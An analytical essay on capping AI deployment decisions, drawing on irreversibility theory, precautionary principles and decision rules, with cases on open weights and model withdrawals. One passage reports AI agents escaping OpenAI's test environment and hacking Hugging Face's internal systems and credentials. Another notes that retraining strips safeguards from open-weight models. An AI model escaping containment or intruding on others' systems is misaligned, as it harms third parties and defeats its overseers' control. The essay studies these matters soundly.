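# Capping the size of AI deployment decisions that are hard to reverse

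## AI deployment decisions and what makes them hard to reverse

An AI deployment decision is a choice about who or what may use an AI model, with which permissions, in how many copies and at what level of capability. Examples include opening a chatbot to the public and letting a company's own engineers write code with an unreleased model. Internal use counts because a model can do damage while only its developer has access to it. Developers usually make these choices before they know most of the consequences, and some choices are hard to reverse, such as publishing a model for anyone to download or letting it act on other people's computers. Developers can choose a middle option between going ahead and refusing by deploying on a smaller scale, under a limit fixed beforehand. How much protection the limit gives depends on what it limits and how hard the decision is to undo.

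### What a cap can limit

A deployment can grow in at least five ways. It can reach more users, or the model can gain permissions, such as running programs or spending money. The developer can run more copies at once, put a more capable model behind the same interface, or leave the system in place for longer, which matters because people rearrange their work around it. A deployment can grow in one of these dimensions without growing in the others. A model with ten users and permission to alter a bank's records may well be a bigger commitment than one with ten million users who ask it for recipes. A figure for a deployment's size therefore measures only one dimension, unless someone specifies how to weigh the dimensions against each other.

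A cap is an upper limit on the size of a deployment decision, set before anyone knows the consequences. A level cap limits the total reached. For example, a developer might decide to keep any model that scores above a certain level on a hacking test on the developer's own servers. A step cap limits the increase from one decision to the next, such as by allowing each release at most twice as many users as the last. A speed limit restricts the increase per unit of time, such as by allowing the user base to double at most once a quarter. An exposure cap is a level cap on the number of people or systems a model can affect, such as by confining a trial to two hospitals. It is worth treating separately because a developer can hold exposure fixed while the model's capability rises.

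These caps limit different things. A step cap that allows doubling would let a deployment grow from 1,000 users to 1,024,000 in ten steps, all of which could happen within ten days. A speed limit of one doubling per quarter would spread the same growth over two and a half years but never stop it. A level cap of one million users would stop it, but would also allow a jump from zero to one million users in an afternoon.

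Many of the mechanisms for capping deployment already exist. *Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a proposal from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, lists hard caps on a model's total number of end users, on the number of applications that outside firms may build on it, and on the prompts it accepts and the calls it makes to other software in a given period. The paper proposes these caps as responses to problems after release, but a developer could also impose them at the start. One of its hypothetical scenarios shows how raising a limit on frequency can in effect release a new capability. After a long period of safe use, a company raises the number of prompts that customers may send per hour. Programs that chain prompts together to pursue a goal had been stalling a few minutes into each hour. Under the new limit they work and spread quickly, and people use them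 for political destabilisation and industrial espionage.

### Irreversibility as a matter of degree

Sunstein (2008) points out in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* that every decision is irreversible in one sense, because time runs one way and people can't change what they have already done. If a company had a chatbot online last Tuesday, for example, it can't change that fact. This sense of "irreversible" applies to every act, so it doesn't help distinguish one decision from another.

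In the more useful sense, irreversibility is the degree to which returning to an earlier state is costly, slow or impossible. Sunstein, a legal scholar, suggests treating it as a continuum instead of a yes-or-no question. People can pay to restore developed land, and even lost forests, but sometimes the expense is prohibitive, and sometimes, as with a death, no amount of money can restore what was lost.

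It makes sense to judge the time needed to withdraw an AI system by how fast the harm from it grows. Suppose that the harm from a faulty system doubles every week. If the developer takes a day to withdraw the system, the harm grows by about a tenth in the meantime. If it takes ten weeks, the harm grows about a thousandfold before the withdrawal succeeds. A speed limit leaves the time needed for withdrawal unchanged but slows the system's spread, so the harm grows less in that time.

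The delay in correcting a fault also includes the time before anyone notices it. O'Brien and colleagues give several reasons to expect late discoveries: some misuse appears only once real adversaries have access, some harms take time to develop, and researchers keep finding ways to get more out of a model already in use, such as connecting it to new tools. A quick off switch shortens only the time it takes to act after the fault is noticed.

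Irreversibility differs from severity. Sunstein remarks that losing a wisdom tooth is permanent but calls for no special precautions. Permanence makes an outcome worse only if the outcome is already bad. A harm can also be grave but still open to repair or compensation. Sunstein's earlier *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) separates the two, treating each as its own reason for extra precaution.

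Sunk cost is a further idea that travels under the same name. Economists call an investment irreversible when the investor can't recover the money, as with advertising, or office equipment that resells for much less than it cost. By that standard a training run for a large model is irreversible from the day the developer pays for the computing. But the money is gone whether the developer then releases the model, shelves it or withdraws it later, and so the sunk cost by itself says nothing about how hard the release would be to undo. What links the economic sense to deployment is the point Sunstein takes from investment theory: whoever commits now gives up the chance to wait for better information. (Economists have a measure for a closely related loss, quasi-option value, the expected gain from keeping a choice open until more is known.)

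He adds a sense from environmental ethics, in which a loss is irreversible because the thing lost was unique and money can't replace it, as with an extinct species. In *Irreversibility*, Sunstein (2010) treats both ideas, flexibility and uniqueness, as relevant to public health and medical practice too. The uniqueness sense applies more narrowly to AI deployment, where it explains why even a generous payment may not make up for leaking someone's medical history.

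### Withdrawing a model and undoing its effects

People who call a deployment reversible often mean that the developer can switch the model off. Switching it off returns the model to its earlier state but may do nothing for the people and systems the model has already affected.

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three requirements for exactly restoring the state that existed before an AI agent acted. AI agents are models that carry out tasks by operating other software. First, someone must have recorded that state in full, in a version history or a copy made before the agent acted. Second, whoever is responsible for the agent must already be able to restore that state without another person's help. Third, no outside party may have seen, received or acted on the changed state in the meantime. A log of the agent's actions can meet the first requirement without meeting the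 other two.

The scale built from these requirements has five classes, R0 to R4. R1 requires true restoration. R2 allows compensation, where some difference remains but is bounded and the responsible party accepts it. Intentionally sending content to outsiders belongs in R4, the top class, even if the sender can delete the stored message, because a backup cannot undo disclosure. An action with several effects takes the class of its least reversible one, and an action the classifier doesn't recognise goes into R4 by default. The scale deliberately leaves out severity, so an R2 action may still do serious harm before the compensation arrives.

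Reversing a deployment can also cause damage. Waghmare and Sufi give the example of an agent that edits a shared file. Restoring the saved copy removes the agent's edit, along with anything a colleague has written since. The longer a deployment runs, the more legitimate work builds on it, and the less anyone wants to restore the old state in full.

*Revisable by Design* (2026), a theoretical paper on agents that receive new instructions halfway through a task, similarly sorts actions into four kinds: those with nothing to undo, those with an exact inverse, those the agent can only compensate for, and those it cannot compensate for. Its main proposition is that once an agent has taken a compensable action, nothing it does afterwards can avoid the resulting loss. The loss has to be reduced beforehand, through tools that make actions reversible by default or workflows that postpone irreversible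 steps. For example, an email program can hold each message for ten minutes before sending it. The proposition follows more or less directly from the definitions, so it is not a discovery about agents, but it rightly places responsibility on whoever decides what the agent may access.

### Published weights

A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone with a copy and suitable hardware can run the model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two releases by OpenAI. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which it ran on its own service. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, so OpenAI went back to an earlier version. It could not do the same for gpt-oss-120b, because it published that model's weights later that year. People now download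 them more than three million times a month from one site alone.

OpenAI could stop offering the file, and Casper and colleagues grant that this can make a model much less accessible. But nobody has a reliable way to stop people from using and sharing existing copies. A single surviving copy is enough to restart distribution, so withdrawing the file after an hour may not be much more effective than withdrawing it after a year.

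A model's behaviour on release day is also a poor guide to what the publisher has permanently released. Users can remove any filter that sits outside the model, and they can retrain the model on a modest set of examples to remove its refusals. According to Casper and colleagues, enough of this retraining can strip the safeguards from any model, and protective techniques can at best make the work onerous. The publisher has therefore permanently released the model's underlying capability. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), drawing on earlier work by Kapoor and colleagues, notes that the developer of an open-weight model can't rescind access and can't monitor or moderate use. Without monitoring, the developer loses much of its ability to find out whether it should withdraw the model.

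Limits on users, prompts per hour or permissions all depend on the developer controlling access to the model, and O'Brien and colleagues call such restrictions largely unenforceable for open models. Once a model has been openly published, the only cap that still works is the level cap, which limits how capable a model the developer is willing to publish.

None of this shows that publishing gpt-oss-120b was dangerous. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, OpenAI's pre-release tests put the model only 1.2 percentage points behind the company's frontier closed model on practical biological knowledge relevant to weapons risk, but other models that anyone could download at the time scored about the same. If so, the release probably added less danger than the model's score suggests, although it was still impossible to recall.

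### Hosted models

A hosted model runs on machines the developer controls, and users reach it over the internet, so the developer can limit or withdraw access. O'Brien and colleagues describe five kinds of "deployment corrections": restrictions on particular users, on frequency of access, on features or capabilities, and on kinds of use, and shutdown. As early precedents, they cite Microsoft, which pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of its toxic output, and Meta, which pulled Galactica, a model for scientific writing, after three days because it made things up. Neither had been available long enough for much to depend on it, and O'Brien and colleagues worry that companies will grow less willing to pull a model once many other products rely on it.

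OpenAI met a mild form of that problem in August 2025. When it launched GPT-5 on 7 August, it removed GPT-4o as an option in ChatGPT. Users protested, and four days later Ticong (2025) reported in *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* that paying customers could use the old model again. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced the return on 12 August, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI restores GPT-4o access in ChatGPT after user complaints* (2025). Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Brings GPT-4o Back For Paid ChatGPT Users* reports that OpenAI also promised to give notice before removing models in future.

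OpenAI (2026) later explained that some subscribers had wanted more time to move their work to a new model and preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style. It set the final removal from ChatGPT for 13 February 2026, a little over six months after the first attempt, by which time only 0.1% of users were still choosing the model on a given day. It announced no change for developers who used GPT-4o through its API.

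The decision was technically very easy to reverse, and OpenAI withdrew the model and restored it within days. The difficulty came from customers, and a small group of them was enough to cause it. The episode may be a limited guide to other withdrawals because OpenAI was replacing a product with a newer one. Customers might accept a sudden withdrawal more readily if the company told them the model was dangerous, but they might also have more at stake than a preferred conversational style. For this reason, O'Brien and colleagues want developers to include the possibility of withdrawal in their contracts and arrange fallbacks for users in advance, especially where a shutdown could itself cause deaths.

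Rolling back GPT-4o in April 2025 protected users from then on, but it could not help anyone who had already acted on what the faulty version told them.

### Agents that have acted on outside systems

In July 2026, AI agents that had escaped from OpenAI's test environment broke into the internal systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other people (Fortune, *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*, 2026). By then, OpenAI could do little by switching the agents off, because the consequences were on another company's machines.

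Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) lists the consequences as the company understood them on 16 July. The agents had gained access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several credentials, the keys that services use to identify themselves. The company rebuilt the compromised machines, revoked and replaced the affected credentials, began replacing others as a precaution, and advised its users to replace theirs. It found no evidence that the agents had tampered with its public models and datasets, and it checked that its published software was clean. It was still working out whether the agents had reached data belonging to partners or customers.

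Waghmare and Sufi's requirements classify these consequences fairly well. Rebuilding a machine comes close to restoration. Replacing a credential is compensation, because the old key has still leaked but no longer works. The internal datasets are the hard case, since access is a form of disclosure and no repair can undo it. OpenAI could not have done any of these repairs itself, because it had no right to enter Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face's staff had to do them, so the requirement that the responsible party can restore the earlier state without help was unmet from the start.

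It can also be hard to tell whether a decision has been fully reversed. *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (Sunstein, 2018) allows for losses where something can be done but outsiders may never know whether it was enough. To find out what had happened during its intrusion, Hugging Face had to use AI to analyze a log of more than 17,000 recorded events, which took hours instead of the usual days. The agents had moved through several internal clusters over a single weekend, so the company improved its alerts to make serious signals reach staff within minutes on any day of the week. This makes the next intrusion less irreversible, because staff can respond before the harm grows as much, but it doesn't change what an intruder can do in a given minute.

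### Dependence

In the fourth case, a deployment gradually becomes harder to reverse. A firm gives a model some of its routine work, redesigns the rest around the model, stops training people in the old method and lets the old software lapse. The developer can still withdraw the model at any time, but doing so would cost the firm more each month.

Scholars of technology call this the Collingridge dilemma, after David Collingridge, who described it in 1980. "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen", he wrote, as quoted in Edge's *The Collingridge Dilemma*. By the time the need is clear, change has become expensive and slow. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a UCLA Law Review article, explains that people and institutions adjust their behaviour around a technology, and that groups with an interest in its continuation form and obstruct control. O'Brien and colleagues expect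 the same of AI models, and expect the problem to worsen as more people use them and as they enter more sensitive work. Customers, shareholders and perhaps regulators would then have reasons to resist a withdrawal.

Administrators are also less likely to tear down a nearly finished project than one they have barely begun, so a study of its effects that arrives late may not change anything. Sunstein discusses a 1989 American environmental case in which Stephen Breyer, then an appeals judge, argued that courts should therefore sometimes halt a project before officials have studied its effects. A developer that promises to review a model after a year of heavy use is in much the same position as those administrators.

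Dependence is one reason to set a cap in advance, when few people have a stake in exceeding it. Sunstein uses "precommitment value" for the benefit of limiting one's own later choices to guard against interest groups, short-sightedness or weakness of will. This conflicts with the value of staying flexible, and a cap set too low out of ignorance is as binding as one set well. A limit on single steps is also least effective against dependence, because people can lose control gradually without any one step being large.

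### Losses from delay

Caution is often irreversible too. Sunstein considers a project to drill for oil in Alaska that regulators delay by five years. The oil stays in the ground, but people permanently lose the use of it during those years. Similarly, if a model would help doctors catch a disease earlier, a year's delay harms the patients who would have benefited that year, and releasing the model later does not undo that harm. Sunstein concludes that in environmental policy, every option may involve irreversible losses, in which case the choice depends on how likely and how large each loss is.

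The break-in at Hugging Face is a small, concrete example of how published weights can help defenders. When the company's staff tried to analyse the attack with hosted models from commercial providers, the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands and looked like an attacker's. Hugging Face then turned to GLM-5.2, a model with published weights, and ran it on its own machines. If nobody had published a capable model, the responders would have been slower during the days when speed mattered. Casper and colleagues stress that open releases spread irreversibly, but also credit them with enabling independent safety research on models near the frontier.

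A developer that delays deployment typically loses some benefits but can still deploy later, whereas one that publishes a model's weights cannot take them back. This difference favours waiting only to the extent that the wait is short, the lost benefits are modest, and the developer is likely to learn something useful in the meantime. Delay can also cause permanent losses, such as the death of a patient whom earlier deployment could have saved.

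A cap on size still involves some of each loss. A trial in two hospitals exposes their patients to any flaws in the system, while other hospitals miss the benefits they would have had.

### Risk and deep uncertainty

How to weigh such losses depends on what anyone knows about their probability. Economists, following Frank Knight, speak of risk when it is possible to assign probabilities to the outcomes and of uncertainty when it is not. Sunstein uses "uncertain" loosely for both and notes that Knight's distinction has caused a heated debate. Part of the dispute is whether uncertainty in Knight's sense ever occurs, since a person who has to choose can always be pressed to give a probability. The term "deep uncertainty" avoids this dispute because it requires only that no *well-founded* probabilities are available, even if someone is willing to name some.

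A single deployment usually involves both risk and deep uncertainty. A developer can measure how often a filter misses a familiar type of harmful request by trying thousands of such requests, so this is a question of risk. What people will do with a published model in three years is deeply uncertain. By then, others will have retrained it and connected it to tools that don't yet exist, so more testing of today's model reduces the uncertainty only slightly.

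When a developer can estimate the probabilities of possible losses, it can choose the deployment size with the best expected result and justify it on that basis. Under deep uncertainty, it can't calculate expected results with any confidence. If it has kept control of the model, though, it may still know the largest number of patients or computers that a failure could affect, and it can cap that number even when nobody knows how likely the failure is.

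## Precautionary principles and what they say about size

Governments often have to decide about chemicals, crops and medicines before anyone can estimate the probability of harm. Precautionary principles are rules for such cases. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* sums up their common idea as "better safe than sorry" and gives asbestos as an example of what they are meant to prevent. Regulators disregarded the danger because there was no proof that asbestos caused lung disease, and by the time there was, it was often too late to prevent severe damage. The many versions of the principle differ on whether they allow a risky activity on a small scale.

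### The three parts

The philosophers Per Sandin (1999) and Neil Manson (2002) compared versions of the precautionary principle and found that most share a similar structure. A damage condition describes the kind of harm that matters, a knowledge condition describes how much evidence of that harm is needed, and a remedy describes what to do when both conditions hold. For example, a hospital might adopt the rule that if a diagnostic model could cause deaths, and nobody has tested it on patients like the hospital's own, a doctor must check every result.

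Size can matter in any of these parts. A damage condition can have a threshold that small uses never reach. A knowledge condition can be easier to satisfy on a small scale, since a test on 500 patients may justify a trial with 500 more but not nationwide use. The remedy can be a limit on size instead of a ban. The economist Alan Randall, whose version the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, wants remedies to produce evidence as well as protection. The more likely a remedy is to produce evidence, the less proof of danger he requires before using it. This favours capped trials over bans, which protect people but usually produce little evidence about the activity.

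### Rio, Wingspread and the European Commission

Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992) is probably the best-known version of the precautionary principle. A stronger one came from a meeting of 32 scientists, scholars, treaty negotiators and activists at Wingspread, an American conference venue, in January 1998. The Science and Environmental Health Network convened the meeting and published the text in *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998). The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) is a set of guidelines for officials, much more detailed than either.

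| Version | Damage condition | Knowledge condition | Remedy | Effect on size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Nations, Principle 15 | Serious or irreversible damage to the environment | Full scientific certainty is lacking | Governments may not use this as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures | Permits the activity and sets no size |
| SEHN, Wingspread statement | Any threat of harm to human health or the environment | Scientists have not fully established cause and effect | Precautionary measures, with the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity | Forbids the activity at any size until the proponent meets the burden |
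| European Commission | Effects on health or the environment that may breach the chosen level of protection | Scientists have identified a possible danger but cannot determine the risk with enough certainty | Proportionate measures, open to review | Can permit the activity up to a size, or ban it |

Under Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is not a reason to postpone action against a threat of serious or irreversible environmental damage. A government could respond with a ban, a limit or a monitoring programme, provided the measure was cost-effective, and the principle provides no basis for choosing between them.

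Under the Wingspread statement, as SEHN explains it, those responsible for an activity must vouch for its harmlessness. This would apply equally to a farmer with one experimental plot and a company planting a million hectares. The statement doesn't specify how strong the proof must be, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it a misconception that an activity's proponents must prove safety with absolute certainty. They have to show it up to some threshold, which gives them a reason to run tests they might otherwise avoid. The statement also calls on decision-makers to examine the full range of alternatives. These could include a smaller version of the activity, but the statement has no rule for when it would be small enough.

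The Commission comes closest to endorsing caps. It says measures must be proportional to the level of protection society has chosen and must not aim at zero risk. Officials should consider less restrictive alternatives that protect people equally well, such as reducing exposure or adopting provisional limits, though a total ban is sometimes the only possible response. Provisional measures have no fixed end date. They stay in force while the science is inconclusive and the risk still seems too high, and officials revise them as knowledge improves. The Commission also warns that when harm appears only ten or twenty years after exposure, people can reduce the risk only at the time of exposure. For an AI system with slow effects, this is a reason to limit the number of users from the start.

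Companies must prove safety before selling products such as medicines, pesticides and food additives. Even for those, the communication allows exceptional use in tests before approval, which amounts to permission up to a very small size. For most other products, according to EUR-Lex's official summary, *The precautionary principle*, consumers must demonstrate the danger, and regulators decide case by case whether to shift the burden of proof to the producer.

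None of this gives officials a way to calculate a limit. The level of protection is a political choice. The Commission wants officials to be ready to act even when scientists have no dose-response curve, which links the amount of exposure to the amount of harm. Without that curve, officials can choose a limit but can't show that it achieves the protection they want.

### The paralysis objection

Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, rejects strong versions on the ground that such a principle "leads in no direction at all". His argument has four steps:

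1. Under a strong principle, regulators must step in whenever an activity creates a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and regulation is expensive.
2. Regulation is also something people do, so the principle applies to it as well.
3. Every option creates some possible risk of this kind, including strict regulation, light regulation and doing nothing.
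4. The principle therefore forbids every option, and a principle that forbids every option cannot help anyone choose.

A strong precautionary principle forbids any option that might cause harm, so it can't favour a small step over a large one, for the same reason that it can't favour action over inaction. For example, releasing a model that reads medical scans, withholding it and limiting it to two hospitals all put some patients at risk, so the principle forbids all three. A smaller step reduces the expected harm, but harm remains possible at any size above zero, and that possibility is enough to trigger the principle.

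Randall replies that the objection depends on two hidden assumptions: that any risk at all triggers the principle, and that the risks of acting and of not acting are about equal. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy agrees and calls Sunstein's target a straw man, because most versions apply only to severe dangers and past regulation shows that the two risks usually differ. The straw man charge seems right about Principle 15, which concerns serious or irreversible damage, but it is less convincing about the Wingspread statement, which sets no minimum severity for the harms it covers. Sunstein's *Paralyzing Principle*, published by the Cato Institute, defines the strong version partly by its lack of such a minimum, so his objection does apply to a real version of the principle.

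He objects to weak versions such as Principle 15 for a different reason. He says they are trivial, because everyone already accepts that people may act without absolute proof. Asbestos is evidence against that claim. The philosopher Daniel Steel also argues that the weak version has practical consequences, because it rules out decision methods that would lead to inaction whenever information is missing. For example, cost-benefit analysis needs numerical probabilities, so regulators who lack them would have to use another method.

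### Narrower principles and maximin

Sunstein later proposed two principles with narrower damage conditions. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, he argues that when a harm is irreversible and regulators don't know how large or likely it is, they should pay for an "option" to prevent it later. How much they should pay is a question for economics. For an AI developer, keeping that option might mean accepting slower deployment.

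Under Sunstein's other principle, regulators should take precautions against the worst case when an outcome could be catastrophic. *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2006) gives three grounds for this. People sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of a catastrophic loss. Politicians tend to delay precautions that cost money now and bring benefits only in the distant future. Regulators may also face uncertainty instead of risk. These are good reasons to take more precautions than usual, but they don't determine how many more.

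The philosopher Stephen Gardiner (2006) uses a more exact rule called maximin, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is best. The rule needs no probabilities, but it can be absurdly cautious. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of one option that yields 7 or 6 and another that yields 15 or 5. Someone following maximin would choose the first, giving up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1.

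Gardiner therefore accepts maximin only under four conditions, which he adapts from John Rawls:

- The decision-makers have no reliable information about probabilities.
- They care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
- The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes.
- The outcomes under consideration are realistic.

The requirement that rejected options have unacceptable outcomes can produce a size limit. Suppose a hospital group is considering an AI system that edits patient records, and its staff could rebuild at most 5,000 corrupted records by hand. Under plain maximin, the group should refuse even a trial on ten records, because refusing guarantees that the system corrupts none. Under Gardiner's conditions, maximin gives no reason to reject a trial on 3,000 records, because staff could repair the worst result, but it does give a reason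 to reject deployment across a million records if the other conditions hold. The group can therefore set a cap of 5,000 records without estimating the probability of failure, as long as it is sure that a failure can't spread to other records.

Martin Peterson reaches a similar result with a rule that excludes any option with a non-zero chance of an outcome below a fixed floor. The rule doesn't determine which of the remaining options to choose, so it works as a level cap and leaves the exact size open.

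Maximin also ignores what people give up by being cautious. Sven Ove Hansson illustrates this with a lake that seems to be dying. Officials can add iron acetate or do nothing. The death of the lake counts as −12, and the harm iron acetate does to animals that drink the water counts as −5. One group of scientists believes the treatment will save the lake, another that the lake will recover anyway, and a third that it will die in either case. The worst result is −17 with treatment and −12 without, so maximin favors doing nothing. A rival rule, minimax regret, compares each result with the best that officials could have achieved if the same scientists were right. Officials could fall short of that best result by at most 5 with treatment but by as much as 7 without it, so this rule favors treatment.

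Hansson considers maximin the properly precautionary rule, because precaution means avoiding the worst case. Anthony Chisholm and Harry Clarke prefer minimax regret because it gives some weight to lost benefits. Neither rule can lead to treating one bay of the lake first, because the example's only options are treating the whole lake and not treating it at all. A decision rule can select a small step only if someone has included it as an option, which is a practical reason to follow the Wingspread advice to examine every alternative.

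Greg Bognar objects that maximin is unnecessary even where Gardiner's conditions hold. He argues that someone who treated all outcomes as equally likely and maximised expected value would make the same choices, and could use the method in other cases too. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that equal probabilities create an illusion of control when nobody knows the real ones. They also make the answer depend on how someone divides up the possibilities. If "the model fails" and "the model succeeds" are the only outcomes listed, failure has a probability of a half, but splitting failure into three kinds raises it to three quarters.

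### Proportionality as consistency and efficiency

Steel's version, from a 2015 book, responds to the paralysis objection. He splits proportionality into two requirements, consistency and efficiency. Consistency means that the principle must not also recommend against the precaution it recommends. Efficiency means choosing the least costly precaution that passes this test.

To apply the principle, regulators first set a safety target and define harm as missing that target. They then choose the least demanding standard of evidence that still gives consistent advice. For example, they might consider banning the model that reads medical scans. If a merely conceivable harm is enough to justify action, they must ban the model because it might mislead doctors, but must also reject the ban because patients might go undiagnosed. To avoid this contradiction, they have to require more evidence, perhaps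 a known mechanism of harm or results from a similar system. If the evidence that the model misleads doctors meets the higher standard and the evidence of harm from the ban doesn't, they should ban the model. If both meet it, they have to raise the standard further or look for another precaution.

On grounds of efficiency, regulators should limit the model to two hospitals rather than ban it if the limit meets the safety target equally well and deprives patients of less benefit. This gives a clearer reason for a cap than the Commission's list of less restrictive measures, but it depends on knowing that two hospitals meet the target and that twenty would not. Where the uncertainty is deep, nobody may know this. Regulators can then apply the method more safely to a target defined by exposure, such as "no failure may affect more than 10,000 patients", than to one defined by the probability of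 a death.

### The ruin argument

Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, defend a much stricter rule for a much smaller set of cases, those that risk ruin, meaning a loss from which the whole system can never recover. Examples include the extinction of a species and a gambler losing his entire fortune, which leaves him with nothing left to bet.

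Part of their argument concerns repetition. If each attempt at an activity independently has a probability *p* of causing ruin, the probability of at least one ruin in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. A 0.1% chance of ruin may look acceptable once, but over 1,000 attempts the probability is 1 − 0.999^1,000, or about 63%, and over 5,000 it is above 99%. Someone who keeps accepting such risks because each one is small and the last one turned out well will almost certainly be ruined eventually.

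Splitting a deployment into smaller steps doesn't by itself change this result. If a single large release has a 0.1% chance of causing ruin, and each of ten smaller releases has a 0.01% chance, the total chance of ruin is still almost 0.1%. Smaller steps help if people learn enough from each one to make the next safer. If the chance of ruin starts at 0.1% and halves with each release, the total stays below 0.2% however many releases follow.

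The other part concerns the size of the loss. Taleb and colleagues measure harm as destruction added up over the time it lasts. Ruin lasts forever, so they treat its harm as infinite, and even a tiny chance of infinite harm outweighs any finite benefit. They conclude that cost-benefit analysis doesn't apply and that people should avoid any genuine risk of ruin.

Below the level of ruin, size matters a great deal in their account. A fall from ten metres injures a person more than ten times as badly as a fall from one metre, and they expect the same pattern in anything fragile that has survived: one large shock does more damage than many small ones that add up to the same amount. For this reason they don't apply the principle to small-scale pollution. They also accept nuclear energy in small quantities, because the damage from an accident stays local, and want direct analysis to determine how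 small is small enough. They want severe limits on genetically modified crops, because the plants can spread and cross with wild relatives, so that even a small planting could affect the whole system. In their terms, limiting a hosted model to two hospitals resembles a small reactor. Published weights look more like the crops, since other people can copy them without limit, though copying alone doesn't show that a model could cause ruin. (Harms that spread by themselves are the main reason a small step can fail to protect anyone.)

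The obvious objection is that the argument rules out too much. If any possibility of infinite harm outweighs every finite benefit, it also outweighs the benefits of refusing a technology, because refusal has some chance of leading to ruin too. A society that rejects a technology might lack it when a pandemic or a famine arrives. When both options carry an infinite expected loss, comparing those losses can't settle the choice, which leads back to the paralysis Sunstein described in the cases that matter most. Other critics, cited in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, add that people developed many safety-improving inventions through trial and error, which required taking risks.

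Taleb and colleagues have replies to much of this. They treat some risks as practically zero because the earth has survived trillions of natural variations. A person who crosses the road risks only one life, they argue, because the mistake doesn't spread, and they accept progress by trial and error as long as each error stays local. They dismiss the appeal to famine as a red herring because they think hunger results from bad policy and has simpler remedies. This last reply is their weakest, because it depends on facts about agriculture and wouldn't apply to a technology that was the only good defence against some other catastrophe.

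The arithmetic also doesn't support so general a conclusion. A 0.1% risk is intolerable if people repeat it a thousand times, but a one-in-a-billion risk repeated a thousand times adds up to only about one in a million. Ruin becomes certain only over unlimited attempts, and the number of deployment decisions is finite. The argument is persuasive when the risk is systemic, people will take it often, and there is reason to think its probability isn't negligible. To apply the argument, someone must first decide which risks are genuine, so it needs a knowledge condition, as every other version of the principle does.

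### Two precautionary decisions in 2025

AI companies began to act on this kind of reasoning in 2025. In May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), safeguards that its policy reserved for models able to significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that the model could do this, but said it could no longer clearly rule it out as it had for earlier models. It called the decision precautionary and provisional. The safeguards consisted of filters aimed at weapons-related requests and tighter security around the model's weights.

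In July, OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, which browses the web and operates a virtual computer for its user. The company treated it as "High" capability in biology and chemistry under its Preparedness Framework, the policy that links its safeguards to measured dangers. The threshold for that rating was the ability to meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the system met this threshold, but it activated the corresponding safeguards anyway.

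Both decisions fit the three-part structure. The damage condition was help with weapons that could kill many people, the knowledge condition was that the companies had not ruled out such help, and the remedy was a set of safeguards. Both companies also shifted the burden of proof, because they applied the safeguards when they lacked good enough evidence that a model was safe, without waiting for evidence that it was dangerous. The shift was smaller than the one the Wingspread participants wanted, because each company set its own standard of proof and judged whether it had met it.

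Neither company used its classification to cap the number of users, limit growth or make a wider release conditional on the results of a smaller one. Anthropic sold access to Claude Opus 4 from the day of the announcement, and OpenAI opened ChatGPT agent to paying subscribers within days. ChatGPT agent had a monthly message quota, but it depended on the subscription price, not on the biology rating.

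Filters may well have been a better choice than a cap on users for this danger. A single competent attacker could cause a catastrophe, so cutting the number of users from ten million to one million would reduce the chance of serving such an attacker by a factor of ten at best, and by less if attackers try harder than other people to get access. A cap would do more against a fault that affects all users in the same way, such as bad medical advice, because the number of people harmed would rise in proportion to the number of users.

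## Waiting, learning and the value of a small start

Precautionary principles mostly concern how to act on current knowledge, but economists have also studied how to choose when more information will arrive later. In 1974, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, analysed projects that nobody can undo, such as building on a natural area. If a planner expects to learn more about the land's value, comparing the average benefits of building and preserving leaves out the value of being able to use that knowledge, which she loses by building now. Arrow and Fisher called this value quasi-option value. It exists even if the planner is indifferent to risk. Henry showed that planners who replace uncertain future values with their averages will choose the irreversible project too often.

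### A two-period example

Suppose a developer can release any share of a product now and more of it later, but can never recall what it has released. Full release earns 1 now. In the later period, it earns another 10 if the product is safe, with probability 0.8, or loses 30 if the product is harmful, with probability 0.2. Full release therefore earns an average of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2 in the later period. Partial release earns or loses in proportion.

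Suppose also that the developer will find out between the two periods whether the product is safe, however much of it is in use. This is learning by waiting, and it might happen because a laboratory is about to finish a study.

- If the developer releases everything now, it gets 1 + 2 = 3. The news comes too late to help, because the developer can't recall anything.
- If it releases nothing now, it can release everything later if the product is safe and nothing if it is harmful. This is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8.

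Without the news, waiting would be worth 2, because the developer would have to release later on the same odds. The news raises that value to 8, so the quasi-option value is 6. A developer that forgot about the news would prefer immediate release, which is worth 3, to waiting, which it would value at 2. Subtracting 6 from the value of immediate release corrects the comparison.

Waiting can still be the better choice when the news might not arrive. If it arrives with probability *q*, waiting is worth 2 + 6*q*, which is more than 3 whenever *q* is above one sixth.

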